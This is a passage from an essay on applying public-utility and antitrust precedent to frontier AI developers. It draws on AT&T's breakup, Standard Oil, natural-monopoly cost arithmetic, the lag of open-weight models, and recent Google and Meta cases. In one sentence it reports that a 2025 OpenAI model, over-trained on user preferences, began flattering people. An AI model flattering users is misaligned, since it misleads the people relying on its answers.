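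The Pentagon defended AT&T again. In February 1981, a month after the trial began, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the attorney general that command of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. He later told the Senate that he had urged the Justice Department to drop the case. Boiling recounts that William Baxter, head of the department's antitrust division, told the press that spring that he intended to "litigate it to the eyeballs". In June the Defense Department finished a study predicting that a breakup would have a "lethal long-term effect" on national security communications.

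AT&T offered the Pentagon's study as evidence. In his ruling that August in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Judge Greene (1981) found that the Defense Department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the study's technical parts and that nobody at the department had seriously checked them. He admitted the study because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight. He also criticized Defense officials for helping the government's opponent in the lawsuit.

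A cabinet task force asked President Reagan to drop the case, but the decision fell to Baxter, who worried that AT&T would use its regulated telephone business to subsidize its other businesses. In September Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence supported the government's basic claims. AT&T's executives began to think seriously about settling.

AT&T and William Baxter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, announced their deal on January 8, 1982. AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. It kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance business, and was freed from the 1956 ban on selling computers. Most of the press thought AT&T had won, since it had kept its most profitable parts. Judge Greene approved the agreement that August after adding conditions, including one that barred AT&T from electronic publishing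 over its own lines for seven years. The Pentagon got a requirement that the separated companies provide a single point of contact for emergencies. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984, and local rates rose, as AT&T had predicted.

The Defense Department made much the same argument in both cases, and the biggest difference was the official who received it. Brownell was already looking for a way out of the case in 1953. Baxter wanted a breakup, and the judge in his case distrusted the Pentagon's evidence. Military importance gives a company a powerful advocate inside the government but doesn't guarantee that the advocate will prevail.

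AT&T was a regulated utility, an important military supplier, a wartime possession of the government and a defendant in several antitrust cases, and in some years it was three of these at once. If frontier AI developers follow the same path, they will offer to accept supervision when they face a legal threat, and the settlement will also protect them from competitors. A commission will then regulate their prices. If antitrust officials pursue a developer, the Pentagon will probably take its side. A wartime government takeover would probably be brief and protect shareholders. Vail took six years to reach his first settlement, and another seventy passed before the courts approved the breakup, so evidence from 2025 and 2026 can test only the early parts of this sequence.

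### Lessons for AI from telecommunications

In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, David Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, draws encouraging lessons from the years after AT&T lost its monopoly. He observes that mobile networks cost billions to build and that the United States still has several competing ones, so the high cost of training AI models need not leave only one developer. Whether AI is a natural monopoly is a separate legal and economic question, but the presence of five American frontier developers in 2026 is consistent with his view so far.

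Lawrence's best evidence is about equipment. In 1968 the FCC's *Carterfone* decision ended AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' devices to its network. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and customers eventually got answering machines, fax machines and modems. After the settlement, AT&T's former local companies also reduced the share of their equipment they bought from Western Electric, from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. He worries that AI developers could use app stores or restrictive licenses the way AT&T used its ban on attachments, and suggests that standard interfaces might prevent this.

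Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) looks instead at the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tried to bring competition to local telephone service and cable television by making established companies open their networks. The essay recommends regulating how dominant companies behave rather than the details of the technology. An independent agency would first guarantee fair access to chips, cloud computing and models, then address safety, civil rights and other harms. The essay puts access first, arguing that nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This is true of outside auditors, but a government can demand access for safety inspectors without opening a model to the developer's competitors, so the two steps need not come in that order.

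The essay acknowledges that after the 1996 Act the companies merged until a few large ones dominated again. In 2005, one of AT&T's former local companies bought AT&T for $16 billion and took its name. The Act tried to create competing services by making established companies sell access wholesale, but Pai, who opposed this kind of regulation, adds that few households ever signed up for them. Competition came largely from mobile phones, cable companies and internet calling. *Carterfone* has a better record, probably because it required less of the regulator. The FCC had to make AT&T let customers connect other companies' devices to its network, whereas after 1996 it had to settle the terms on which competitors used each other's networks. For AI, a rule that customers can move their data and software between models looks more promising than a regulated wholesale price for model access.

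Pai also warns officials to be suspicious when companies arrive "bearing commitments", because such offers usually serve the company. He was speaking about telephone networks in 2013, but the advice applies to any voluntary agreement between a government and AI developers. Officials could also ask whether smaller competitors can afford to meet the same terms.

Brookings says that AI is not telecommunications, but that new technology creates bottlenecks in both. Lawrence calls his comparison of the two "a highly imperfect analogy". Telephone networks carry what their users say, whereas AI models produce content from material whose creators may get nothing in return. AI also changes much faster than telephony did. After the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, AT&T still made customers connect competitors' telephones through a protective device that only it supplied, and the FCC did not remove the need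 for the device until 1979. OpenAI went from its first GPT model to GPT-4 in less than half that time.

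## Whether frontier AI fits the law of public utilities

The usual argument for regulating AT&T was that telephone service was a natural monopoly, but American utility law has also covered many businesses to which that argument barely applies. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Vanderbilt University law professor Sitaraman (2026) mentions railroads, banks, airlines, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses, and writes that no mechanical test decided which businesses belonged. They had a family resemblance, so we can assess whether frontier AI belongs with them by going through the features they tended to share.

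### What utilities have in common

Utilities usually supply something that people need for another purpose. A bakery, for example, buys electricity to run its ovens. Frontier models fit this description well, since many companies build their own products on them.

Utilities also tend to sell services rather than goods. Customers can't trade services the way they trade goods, and Sitaraman thinks this gives the provider social and economic power. A customer of a closed model depends on the developer's servers for every answer. An open-weight model is more like a good, because the customer can keep a copy that the developer can't switch off.

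In most of these businesses, something also limits competition. The market may be a natural monopoly or have room for only a few firms, or the service may become more valuable as more people join it, as a telephone network does. Firms may need to connect with each other, as postal services in different countries do. A company may also have what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly over customers who would find it too expensive to leave. Functional monopoly probably fits AI best, because a customer such as a health ministry with an advice line built on one model would find it hard to leave.

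Sitaraman groups the aims of utility law under industrial policy, fair commercial practices and social goals. Regulators wanted companies to build reliable systems across whole regions, treat similar customers alike, and serve people whom an ordinary business would have ignored. Many of the rules protected businesses, such as a farmer who depended on one railroad, from other businesses. Because the law both restrained companies and helped them grow, some scholars call it antimonopoly law and others call it regulatory capture, and AT&T's history offers plenty of evidence for both views.

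### Rules for chips, clouds and models

Sitaraman writes that anyone who wants to treat AI as a utility has to decide which parts of the industry to regulate and which tools suit each part. He had worked on both questions with Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the time, for example, the application ChatGPT used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

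They found that many firms sold applications, but that the markets those applications depended on were much more concentrated. A few firms dominated the important stages of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. Models were expensive to train, and some of the companies that trained them also owned the data used in training and the applications built on the models.

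One of their tools is structural separation, which bars a company in one layer from owning a business in another. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center that Sitaraman directs, has since proposed a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the center's list of papers, lists this idea among reforms for Congress to consider after a crash in AI investment, along with turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud.

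Nondiscrimination rules require a company to offer similar customers the same terms. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts how American railroads gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 percent while small businesses and farmers paid full price. Regulators responded by making rate schedules more transparent. A similar rule today would stop a cloud company from overcharging a developer whose models compete with its own. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends equal access mainly to protect small businesses, which might otherwise pay more or get no service. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* adds that a public cloud would give everyone a fair price to compare against.

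The toolkit also includes rate regulation and interoperability rules, which make it easier to combine or switch suppliers. A draft by Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) also had a section on entry restrictions and licensing, but the published article has no separate section on them. Entry control was among the most valuable benefits AT&T got from the Communications Act of 1934, so a utility law without it would be much less attractive to the largest developers.

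Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before harm occurs because they expect antitrust suits to work less well. They answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the industry's structure is fairly stable even though the models are not, and that delay gives companies time to entrench themselves. This is persuasive for the cloud, where the three companies they named are still the usual suppliers. It is weaker for models, partly because open models, which they described as an imperfect substitute for other competition, have improved a great deal since.

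### Sam Altman's meter

The best-known comparison between AI and utilities comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He spoke on March 11, 2026, at an infrastructure conference that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he predicts that intelligence will be a utility like electricity or water and that "people buy it from us on a meter". The meter would count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

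Sitaraman opens his essay with this remark by Altman, and others had already proposed utility regulation, including Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025). But Altman and the scholars mean different things by "utility." An electric company is a utility because it has to connect every house in its territory and needs permission to raise its rates, not because it has a meter. A gas station also sells by the meter, but it can change its prices every morning and close whenever it likes.

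Altman was describing a way to bill customers, and he made clear he dislikes much of what utility commissions do. If computing power runs short, he said, either the price rises and AI goes to the rich, or society makes "central planning" decisions about who gets it, which he thinks almost always go badly. He wants to build enough capacity to avoid that choice. During a shortage, a utility regulator would tell the company how to share out its capacity and what it could charge.

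He was more open to public rules about how people use AI. He said that companies like OpenAI are becoming critical infrastructure and that society should set the limits through the democratic process. That could lead to safety law or rules for government customers without a commission reviewing prices.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* connects the remark to earlier statements about federal support. OpenAI's chief financial officer had expected a federal "backstop" for the company's data center financing, and Altman had said the government would probably end up as the insurer of last resort. Both later backed away from those statements. Gizmodo takes the word "utility" as a quiet return to the idea of federal backing. That is a lot to infer from one word, since most of a utility's money comes from its customers. But AT&T got a guaranteed return for accepting regulation,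 and a company with OpenAI's spending commitments has good reason to want one.

### The cost test

Economists have an exact test for a natural monopoly. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, and suppose two firms produce Q1 and Q2, which add up to Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing Q between the two firms.

Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a frontier model and $20 a year to serve each of 500 million customers. One developer would spend $10 billion on training and $10 billion on service, or $40 per customer. Two developers that each trained a model and split the customers would together spend $20 billion on training and $10 billion on service, or $60 per customer. This market is a natural monopoly because one developer can serve it for less than two can, however they divide the customers.

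Two identical developers would also struggle to survive. If customers see no difference between the models, each developer can gain by undercutting the other until the price is close to $20, the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, neither recovers any of its $10 billion. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its price.

Narechania made this argument about machine learning in 2022. He added that the first product to attract users collects data from them, which improves the product and attracts more users. If he is right on both points, one developer would have lower costs and a better model than its competitors.

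### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that both points are wrong. They begin with the current market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model in recent years. When OpenAI replaced its o3 model with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, its price for a million input tokens fell from $10 to $1.25. Google invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had far more money than anyone else in the field, but it still lost its lead to start-ups.

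Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. Capability also follows a power law, so each further improvement takes far more computing power than the one before. A follower that accepts a slightly weaker model can therefore save most of the cost. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with nineteenth-century railroads. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, the first railroad would have had little time to enjoy its monopoly before someone built a second line for a fraction of the price.

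GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible, and Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. A bigger problem is that V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, so the comparison shows how cheap imitation becomes after that long. If training costs halve every eight months, a $10 billion training run would still cost about $6 billion six months later. A follower that spends much less than that must be training a weaker model or copying what the leader learned.

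Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because the way developers improve models has changed. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on ever more human writing. It now comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and good virtual environments to practice in, and a billion users don't supply either. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as it did in 2025 when one of OpenAI's models began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might become important again for physical work, for instance if a model had to learn an electrician's job by directing a person over video.

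They also point out that the products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, and one may be better at code and the other at mathematics. Customers may keep paying for both even if supplying a single model would be cheaper.

Their last argument is about innovation. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, showed that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to push them to innovate but not so much that they can't profit from a discovery. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to that point, with about four leaders earning good profits for a few months before imitators take those profits away. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would do nothing about it for now. They consider price and quality regulation the worst option, because a regulator would have to choose a direction for research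 when the leading experts disagree. The alternative is to let many companies make large bets and accept that most will fail.

### A cheap follower

Suppose a second developer in the earlier example waits six months and trains a nearly equal model for $1 billion.

| Who trains a model | Training | Service | Total | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 |
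| Two developers at full cost | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $60 |
| A leader and a cheap follower | $11 billion | $10 billion | $21 billion | $42 |

A single developer is still the cheapest arrangement, so the cost test classifies this market as a natural monopoly. This holds even on Goldstein and Salib's own figures. They suggest about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion a year to run it, so serving the market would take $6 billion with one developer and $7 billion with two. They say that what matters is the size of the training cost relative to the market, but the test they cite has no such condition. Their title overstates their finding, which is that a second developer adds little waste and that customers could easily gain more from competition than the waste costs them. They nearly concede this when they call the second railroad a deadweight loss that shrinks over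 time.

Knowing the size of the waste is more useful for policy, because saving customers $2 a year would not justify giving a company a legal monopoly.

The follower in the example can cover its costs with half the customers at $24 each, so the leader has to earn back its $10 billion, or $20 per customer, before the follower arrives. If every customer buys from the leader, it has to charge an annual rate of $40 with a one-year lead, $60 with a six-month lead, and $100 with a three-month lead. Fast imitation protects customers from a lasting monopoly, but if it gets fast enough, nobody can afford to go first. Goldstein and Salib's happy middle depends on how long the lead lasts, which people have measured.

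### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier benchmark scores of the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Both gaps are no longer than Goldstein and Salib's six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of about 4.4 months in September, measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It also found that the best open model was three points behind the leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price.

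The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where governments have unusually strong reasons to want the best model.

Followers have also become useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They report a widespread fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. Yet Anthropic's customers still paid it billions of dollars a month in the third quarter of 2026, when those models were already available. Either many customers will pay a lot for a lead of a few months, or switching is harder than the benchmarks suggest. If the difficulty of switching is the reason, Sitaraman's idea of a functional monopoly describes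 the market better than Goldstein and Salib's account does.

The strongest evidence against them came out after their essay. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This feedback loop doesn't need users, so the argument about reinforcement learning doesn't apply to it. The developer with the best model can use it to build the next one, and may keep its most useful research model to itself indefinitely.

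If a follower starts three months behind and continues at the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast, the gap grows to seven and a half months after a year. By then the follower has made twelve months of progress at the old pace, reaching a point that the leader, with its three-month head start, passed after four and a half months. If the difference in speed lasted several years, the follower would no longer limit the leader's prices much.

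There is little sign of this in public models yet. Raschka's figure is a month newer than METR's. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Companies that are behind can also use AI in their research. Altman has good reason to believe in a lasting lead, but he expects the basic science to become so widely understood that it will "fit on a T-shirt", and thinks infrastructure will separate the companies most.

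For now, natural monopoly is a poor reason to regulate models as utilities. It may become a better one if research keeps speeding up at one or two companies and their competitors can't match it. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and agree that both markets look more concentrated than the market for models. They also describe utility regulation mainly as approving one company and regulating its prices and quality, whereas several of Sitaraman's tools work in a market with five competitors. A lawmaker could accept everything Goldstein and Salib say about models and still require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rent computing power to all developers on equal terms.

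### Setting a price for a frontier model

Rate regulation would be the hardest part of utility law to apply. Suppose Congress told a commission to set a developer's prices the way regulators set AT&T's, by adding a permitted return on capital to the company's costs. The developer owns $60 billion of new chips and spends $14 billion a year on staff, electricity and everything else. The commission permits a 10 percent return, or $6 billion in the first year.

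The commission then has to decide how long the chips will last. If it spreads their cost over six years, customers pay $10 billion a year for them, and the developer may collect $30 billion in the first year. If it chooses three years, customers pay $20 billion a year for the chips, and the developer may collect $40 billion, a third more. The choice depends on a guess about how soon better chips will replace these. If the commission chooses six years and the chips become worthless after three, $30 billion of their cost is still on the books, and either customers pay for useless equipment or shareholders take the loss. Telephone regulators faced the same problem with wires and switchboards, but those could stay in service for decades.

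Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing power. A regulated developer would earn no return on that rent, so it would have the incentive Averch and Johnson described to buy its own data centers, even where renting was cheaper.

The commission would also have trouble defining the product it was pricing. A telephone call in 1965 was much the same product as a call in 1960, but a million tokens can come from a small model or a large one, with a little reasoning or a lot. If the commission capped the price per token, the developer could quietly send customers to a smaller model. If it set a price for one particular model, the developer might replace that model before the hearings ended. Altman said in March that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months. At that rate, a commission that took a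 year to decide would be working from costs more than a hundred times too high.

Someone would also have to pay for failed training runs. If customers paid, the developer would have less reason to be careful, and if shareholders paid, they would want a higher return on the successful runs. With several developers, the commission might even keep prices up by stopping one company from undercutting the rest, as federal regulators did with American airlines until the late 1970s.

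A duty to publish prices and give similar customers the same terms avoids most of this, because the commission doesn't have to value any chips. But AI developers sometimes have good reasons to turn customers away. A duty to serve everyone would need exceptions for people who might use a model to build weapons or break into computers, and the company and the regulator would argue about whom the exceptions covered.

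### Predictions from utility law

If AT&T is the right precedent, Congress will pass a law that gives a new or existing agency continuing authority over the terms on which developers sell their models. Voluntary promises to the White House wouldn't count, and neither would a law that only requires safety reports, because neither gives a regulator authority over those terms. Since this kind of regulation needs both a statute and an agency to carry it out, its absence at the end of 2026 would be only mild evidence against the precedent.

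PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes the growing influence of state utility commissions over where AI companies can build, which they have because they regulate electricity. A commission that makes a data center pay for its own power lines is treating the developer as a large customer of a utility, much like an aluminum smelter. It would be easy to mistake this for regulation of AI companies as utilities.

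The law should also include a duty to serve, which would require developers to accept any lawful customer on published terms and to give notice before withdrawing a model that people depend on. The precedent would fit less well if governments intervened mostly to make developers refuse customers, because utility regulators usually worry that too few people have service.

Some control over prices or entry should follow. For models, entry control is more likely than price control, given the trouble with rate cases. A license that any competent company can get for a reasonable fee is ordinary safety regulation. Licensing starts to resemble the Communications Act when the regulator can reject a new developer because the market already has enough. Price control, if it comes at all, will probably reach cloud computing first, because the product is more standardized and fewer companies sell it.

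The most distinctive prediction is that the leading developers will support all this in return for protection. General statements in favor of regulation are weak evidence because they commit a developer to little, and Altman was already making them to the Senate in 2023. Better evidence would be a developer accepting limits on its prices or profits while asking for something its smaller competitors wouldn't get, such as guaranteed financing. Vail made his bargain under pressure from competitors and an antitrust suit. A leading developer whose competitors were three months behind, and whose investors had stopped lending, would be in a similar position.

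## The Standard Oil breakup and antitrust action against AI firms

Unlike AT&T, which invited regulation, Standard Oil bargained privately with railroads and with the competitors it bought, and governments that objected to the result had to sue the company.

### How Standard Oil won its market

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, when it had at most a tenth of American refining. Refining was a crowded business that mainly produced kerosene for lamps, and freight was one of a refiner's largest costs. Standard could fill whole trains with oil, which saved the railroads money, and they returned some of the saving as secret rebates. Part of Standard's discount therefore reflected real efficiency.

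In 1872, three railroads agreed to raise their oil rates and to favor the members of the South Improvement Company, a group in which Standard was the largest refiner. For crude oil going to Cleveland, a member would get back 40 cents on each barrel it shipped and collect another 40 cents on each barrel its competitors shipped. Oil producers refused to sell to the members, the railroads abandoned the agreement, and Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter before it had moved any oil. But within a few weeks that winter, Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. Some of the sellers later said that Rockefeller had used the scheme to frighten them, which he denied.

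Standard then bought refineries in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York, often paying in its own shares. By about 1880 it refined some 90 percent of American oil.

Pipelines protected Standard Oil's position. In 1879 a group of independent producers opened the Tidewater pipeline, the first to carry oil over the Allegheny Mountains, and for a while competitors could avoid the railroads. Standard built its own long-distance lines and bought a stake in Tidewater. In 1883 the two companies agreed to divide the traffic, 88.5 percent to Standard and 11.5 percent to Tidewater.

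### The states sue first

Corporations at the time generally could not own shares in other corporations, so in 1882 the shareholders of about 40 companies handed their stock to nine trustees, who ran the whole business from New York. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, came across the trust agreement in a book he had bought, and sued in 1890. He based his case on Standard Oil of Ohio's charter rather than antitrust law, arguing that the company had violated the charter by letting outsiders control it. The state's supreme court agreed in 1892.

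The victory changed little, because the trustees formally dissolved the trust but kept running the companies together. In 1899 they put all the companies under Standard Oil of New Jersey, because New Jersey had begun to let its corporations own other corporations.

Other states had similar trouble. Texas expelled a Standard affiliate in 1900, but the affiliate reorganized and soon resumed business. Texas sued again and eventually collected more than $1.6 million in penalties. Missouri sued in 1905 and revealed that a supposedly independent oil company belonged to Standard. A state could fine or expel an affiliate, but no state could reach the parent company in New Jersey.

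The journalist Ida Tarbell, who had grown up in Pennsylvania's oil region, published a long history of Standard Oil in *McClure's Magazine* between 1902 and 1904. In May 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations reported that Standard was still getting secret freight rates, and the Justice Department sued the company that November.

The Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil in May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, a reading known as the rule of reason. Standard lost even under this more lenient test. White thought that bringing so many potential competitors under one owner suggested an intent to monopolize, and that the company's conduct confirmed it. Justice John Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law but accused his colleagues of rewriting the statute.

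The breakup was fairly easy to carry out because Standard Oil of New Jersey was a holding company. It had six months to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 companies in all. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard, now owned about a quarter of each of them.

### What the breakup changed

By 1911 Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 64 percent. Gulf and Texaco had grown on Texas oil that Standard didn't control, and gasoline was overtaking kerosene.

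Standard Oil's defenders point out that kerosene fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885, as the company became dominant. But crude oil also became much cheaper in those years. To judge Standard's effect on the price, we would need to know what kerosene would have cost if the refiners had gone on competing, which nobody can observe.

The breakup didn't make gasoline cheaper. Demand was rising with the number of cars, and the Federal Trade Commission reported in 1917 that the successor companies mostly stayed in their old sales territories. They still had largely the same shareholders, so they had little reason to compete. The companies' shares roughly doubled in value within a year of the breakup, which made Rockefeller richer than ever.

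The breakup's benefits were clearer in technology. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, had found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude, but the head office in New York refused to pay for the equipment. After the breakup the Indiana company could decide for itself, and it was using the process by 1913.

The Decision Magazine's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* notes that many of the successors recombined into today's oil giants. The two largest, which became Exxon and Mobil, merged 88 years after the ruling, in 1999. By then they had many large competitors, so the merger is weak evidence that the breakup failed.

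### The argument over predatory pricing

Standard's critics accused it of predatory pricing, selling below cost until a competitor gives up and then raising the price. In 1958 the economist John McGee went through the trial record, found little evidence that Standard had done this, and argued that it would have been foolish to do so.

Suppose Standard sells 900,000 gallons a month in some region and an independent refiner sells 100,000. If both sell at a cent per gallon below cost, Standard loses $9,000 a month and the independent loses $1,000. The independent can also close until prices recover. If its refinery is worth $40,000, a five-month price war costs Standard more than buying the refinery.

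The economist Basil Yamey replied in 1972 that a price war in one region can pay for itself by making refiners in other regions sell out for less. If losing $18,000 over two months in this region persuades ten refiners elsewhere to accept $5,000 less each, Standard saves $50,000 on those purchases. Malcolm Burns found in 1986 that something like this had happened in tobacco, where competitors sold out for less once the tobacco trust had a reputation for attacking rivals. James Dalton and Louis Esposito reexamined the Standard Oil trial record in 2007 and found considerably more evidence of predatory pricing than McGee had.

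Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard's power came instead from the railroads, which wanted to stop undercutting each other. Standard divided its oil shipments among them so that each got its agreed share of the traffic, and in return the railroads charged Standard's competitors more. If they are right, antitrust officials who worry about AI should focus less on cheap chatbots than on the terms on which developers get computing power.

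McGee has had more influence on judges than his critics have. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs alleging predatory pricing to prove that a company priced below cost and could expect to earn the losses back later. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 would not be enough. The company might still be charging each customer more than it costs to serve them, and with several competitors left it would struggle to recover the losses by raising prices.

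### What a case against an AI developer would need

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for monopolization in 1966. A plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding competitors rather than through a better product, good management or luck.

In *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, Berin, Suzor and Cerione consider the market the hardest part to define for AI. A court could look at chips, cloud services or models separately, or treat them as one integrated business. Even in a case about models alone, the court would have to decide whether open-weight models belong in the same market as closed ones.

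Economists often approach this by asking whether a single owner of every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. Suppose one company owned all the leading closed models and sold 100 million units at $10 each, when each unit costs $4 to serve. It earns $600 million before fixed costs. At $10.50 it earns $6.50 a unit, so it has to keep at least 92.3 million units in sales to do as well as before. If more than 7.7 percent of its sales would go to open-weight models, the increase doesn't pay, and the market has to include those models too. In general, the break-even loss of sales is

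t / (t + m)

where t is the price increase and m is the original profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. High margins make this threshold low, which tends to favor the defendant. On the other hand, a company that can sustain a 60 percent margin probably has customers who don't leave easily.

Monopoly power usually means a very large market share that competitors can't easily erode. In a 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. If the market consisted only of Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's share would be 63 percent by third-quarter revenue, and it would be lower in any realistic market, which would also include Google. It is also harder to argue that a large share will last when competitors can match a leading model within months.

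The plaintiff would also have to prove exclusionary conduct. Paying phone makers to refuse competing assistants might qualify, and so might forcing cloud customers to take a particular model. Charging high prices does not count. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would probably be safe, because American courts rarely make a company share its assets with competitors.

### Google and Meta avoid a breakup

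The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its payments to Apple and other companies for making Google the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and he announced the remedy in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and the company can still pay for non-exclusive default placement.

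Generative AI affected this ruling in two ways. Mehta wrote that Google could not repeat "the same anticompetitive playbook" with its AI products, so he applied the ban to Gemini. But he also thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, which was a reason for leniency. A frontier developer could defend itself with the same reasoning by pointing to a competitor that had recently caught up.

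Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

Google's advertising business survived intact too. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the technology that places advertisements on websites. The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, which runs the auctions, and the software that publishers use to offer their space. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sales. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, explains that the judge considered a breakup too complex and expected rules on data sharing and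 interoperability to achieve the same thing. The publishers' software must now work with competing exchanges as it does with Google's own. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government had asked for.

Brinkema also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya objects that Google invented new tactics whenever it gave up old ones, so conduct rules may not restrain it for long. The European Commission has sided with the critics, taking the view that only selling part of the business would fix the problem (Constantin 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

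The government did worse against Meta. The FTC sued in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the agency had failed to prove Meta still had a monopoly, whether or not it had one earlier. People had moved to TikTok and YouTube during the case, and Meta's own services had become more like them. The FTC is trying to revive the case, and Meta told an appeals court that posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If a market for social networks can change that much in five years, the market for AI models could easily do so before a judge rules.

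That leaves the federal agencies with no wins in three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Their previous big attempt, against Microsoft, also failed. A judge ordered the company to split in two in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year and urged caution about breakups. It also noted that courts had usually broken up companies formed by mergers, which have natural dividing lines. Standard Oil was formed that way, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly grew from within, and it is hard to see where a court would divide them.

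Days after Mehta's ruling, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2025) wrote in *Competition law won't break up Big Tech* that he expected little to change, even though every major American technology company had faced enforcement action in the previous six years and Google had lost three monopolization cases. The Meta and advertising decisions over the following year both fit his prediction.

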